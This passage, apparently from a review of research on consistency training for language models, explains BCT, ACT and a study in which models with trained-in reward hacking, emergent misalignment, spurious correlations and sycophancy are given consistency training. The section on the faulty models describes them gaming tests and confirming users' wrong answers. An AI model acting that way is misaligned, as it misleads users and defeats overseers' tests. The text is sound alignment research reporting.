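Developers can also train for agreement between contexts directly. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua and colleagues introduced a method that starts with pairs of prompts. The *clean* prompt asks a question, and the *wrapped* prompt asks it with a biasing cue added, such as the user's opinion. The model first writes an answer y to the clean prompt. Training then adjusts the weights to make that same answer more likely after the wrapped prompt, by minimizing

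−log π(y | wrapped prompt)

No person has to write the correct answer, because the model's own response to the clean prompt serves as the target.

Irpan and colleagues (2025) developed a variant of the earlier method, BCT, called activation consistency training (ACT). ACT records the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer, while it reads the clean prompt. It then trains the model to compute similar activations while reading the wrapped prompt. The clean prompt's activations stay fixed as the target, so only the processing of the wrapped prompt has to change.

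Even if BCT works perfectly, a model can still give different answers across prompts, because the training copies the randomness in its answers to the clean prompt. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time with the clean prompt, but only 30% of the time when the user suggests the wrong answer. Two runs, one with each prompt, agree 34% of the time. Perfect BCT would raise the model's accuracy with the suggestion to 90%, and agreement would rise to 82%, the same rate as for two runs with the clean prompt.

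If the model is right only 20% of the time on the clean prompt, BCT lowers accuracy on the wrapped prompt from 30% to 20%, even though agreement rises from 0.62 to 0.68. The method is therefore only as good as the model's answers to the clean prompts. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), the training reinforces good behavior in the ordinary aligned models that Irpan and colleagues used, because those models' answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic.

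### When the training spreads a fault

Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested consistency methods on models that were already faulty. They trained faults into seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, producing 108 faulty models. They then had each faulty model generate training data by one of several consistency methods, trained it on that data, and measured how often it misbehaved before and after.

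The faults were of four kinds:

- Models with *reward hacking* exploited flaws in a test, for example by writing code that produced only the expected outputs.
- Models with *emergent misalignment* had learned from narrow examples of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and gave harmful answers on other subjects as well.
- Models with a *spurious correlation* had learned to rate restaurant reviews by an irrelevant word such as "ambiance".
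- Sycophantic models confirmed a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. Their training had contained only users with correct answers.

Besides BCT and ACT, five methods generated new sample answers. The model might produce several answers and keep the one it was most confident in, revise its own draft, or keep only answers that stayed the same in another format.

| Induced fault | Runs in which it became less frequent, all methods | Average change with ACT (percentage points) | Average change with BCT (percentage points) |
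|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The methods that reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually increased sycophancy. Sycophancy fell in only 10% of runs with ACT but in 35% of runs with BCT, so the increase with BCT could easily be due to chance. The paper reports somewhat inconsistent averages for some of the other five methods, so the direction of their effects is more reliable than the size.

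Africa and Mani attribute the contrast to how stable each fault is. A model hacks rewards in many different ways, so no single trick persists when the model is trained for agreement. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, which the training can reinforce. As evidence, they compared the training answers that an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts, and found that the two models' answers differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This fits the explanation, but it compares two models rather than one model in several contexts.

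They attribute the increase in sycophancy after BCT and ACT to the faulty models already being sycophantic on the clean prompts. In their example, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so the model has no opinion to agree with. The explanation works only if the first round of training had made the models give praise and confirmation even when users had claimed nothing.

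As a control, Africa and Mani trained four of the models on their own greedy answers, with no selection or revision. This lowered reward hacking by 7.1 percentage points, emergent misalignment by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.7. Choosing the most confident answer raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and revising drafts raised it by 7.8. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own text, while the increase in sycophancy comes from the extra steps meant to enforce consistency.

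The effect of consistency training on sycophancy also depended on whether the model had already been post-trained. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models, but the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani credit RLHF with protecting the instruction-tuned models, but those models had also been through other post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. For the other faults, starting from the base or instruction-tuned version made little difference.

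After consistency training, the models' average compliance score on a benchmark of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, although it had reduced reward hacking in smaller models. There was only one run per condition at the 70-billion-parameter size.

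The study measures how often the models misbehaved, not how often their decisions matched, so it doesn't show how much consistency the training achieved. One of its examples also raises the question of which contexts should receive the same answer. In the emergent misalignment example, the clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Risk tolerance is relevant to financial advice, so a model that learns to ignore it becomes more consistent but less useful, like the models that Dierking and colleagues could no longer steer.

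### The case for optimizing consistency

Pres and colleagues accept that consistency training can go wrong, and still argue that developers should do more of it. Sycophancy, sensitivity to paraphrase and contradictory factual claims look like separate problems, and developers usually treat them with separate fixes. Pres and colleagues treat them all as broken relations between answers, which one kind of objective could address. They propose to maximize

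ordinary training objective + λ · E[φ]

Here φ scores a pair of answers, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. When the two answers should be the same, E[φ] equals cross-context agreement minus 1, so this objective rewards agreement directly.

They argue that this is practical because judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing the right answer. Another language model can do the judging and generate the related prompts. They also hope the effect will generalize, much as instruction tuning teaches a model to follow kinds of instructions it never saw in training.

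An objective that rewards only agreement doesn't favor the correct answer. For example, a model might give the right answer 70% of the time with neutral wording, but only 10% of the time when the user states a wrong opinion. If training can adjust the two probabilities separately, it lowers the 70% and raises the 10%. The higher probability starts closer to 50%, so it falls below 50% before the lower one can rise above it. Training then moves the model toward the wrong answer in both contexts. BCT avoids this by using the answer to the neutral prompt as a fixed target. The ordinary training objective can also prevent this if it rewards correct answers strongly enough.

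Pres and colleagues warn that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless. They say strict consistency might also hurt performance on tasks that require sensitivity to context, and they leave open the question of when the added robustness is worth the rigidity. They also note that larger general-purpose models have often made hand-built structure obsolete. Their proposal constrains the model's behavior and leaves its architecture unchanged.

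Someone still has to specify which prompts belong together and how their answers should relate, which could be as hard as specifying the behavior itself. Pres and colleagues argue that it is easier. Their argument is convincing for paraphrases and the order of options, where almost everyone agrees that the answer should stay the same, but less so for a user's values or appetite for risk, which should change some decisions and not others. Pres and colleagues recommend targeting particular inconsistencies that developers have identified as faults, and they don't want models to be perfectly consistent.
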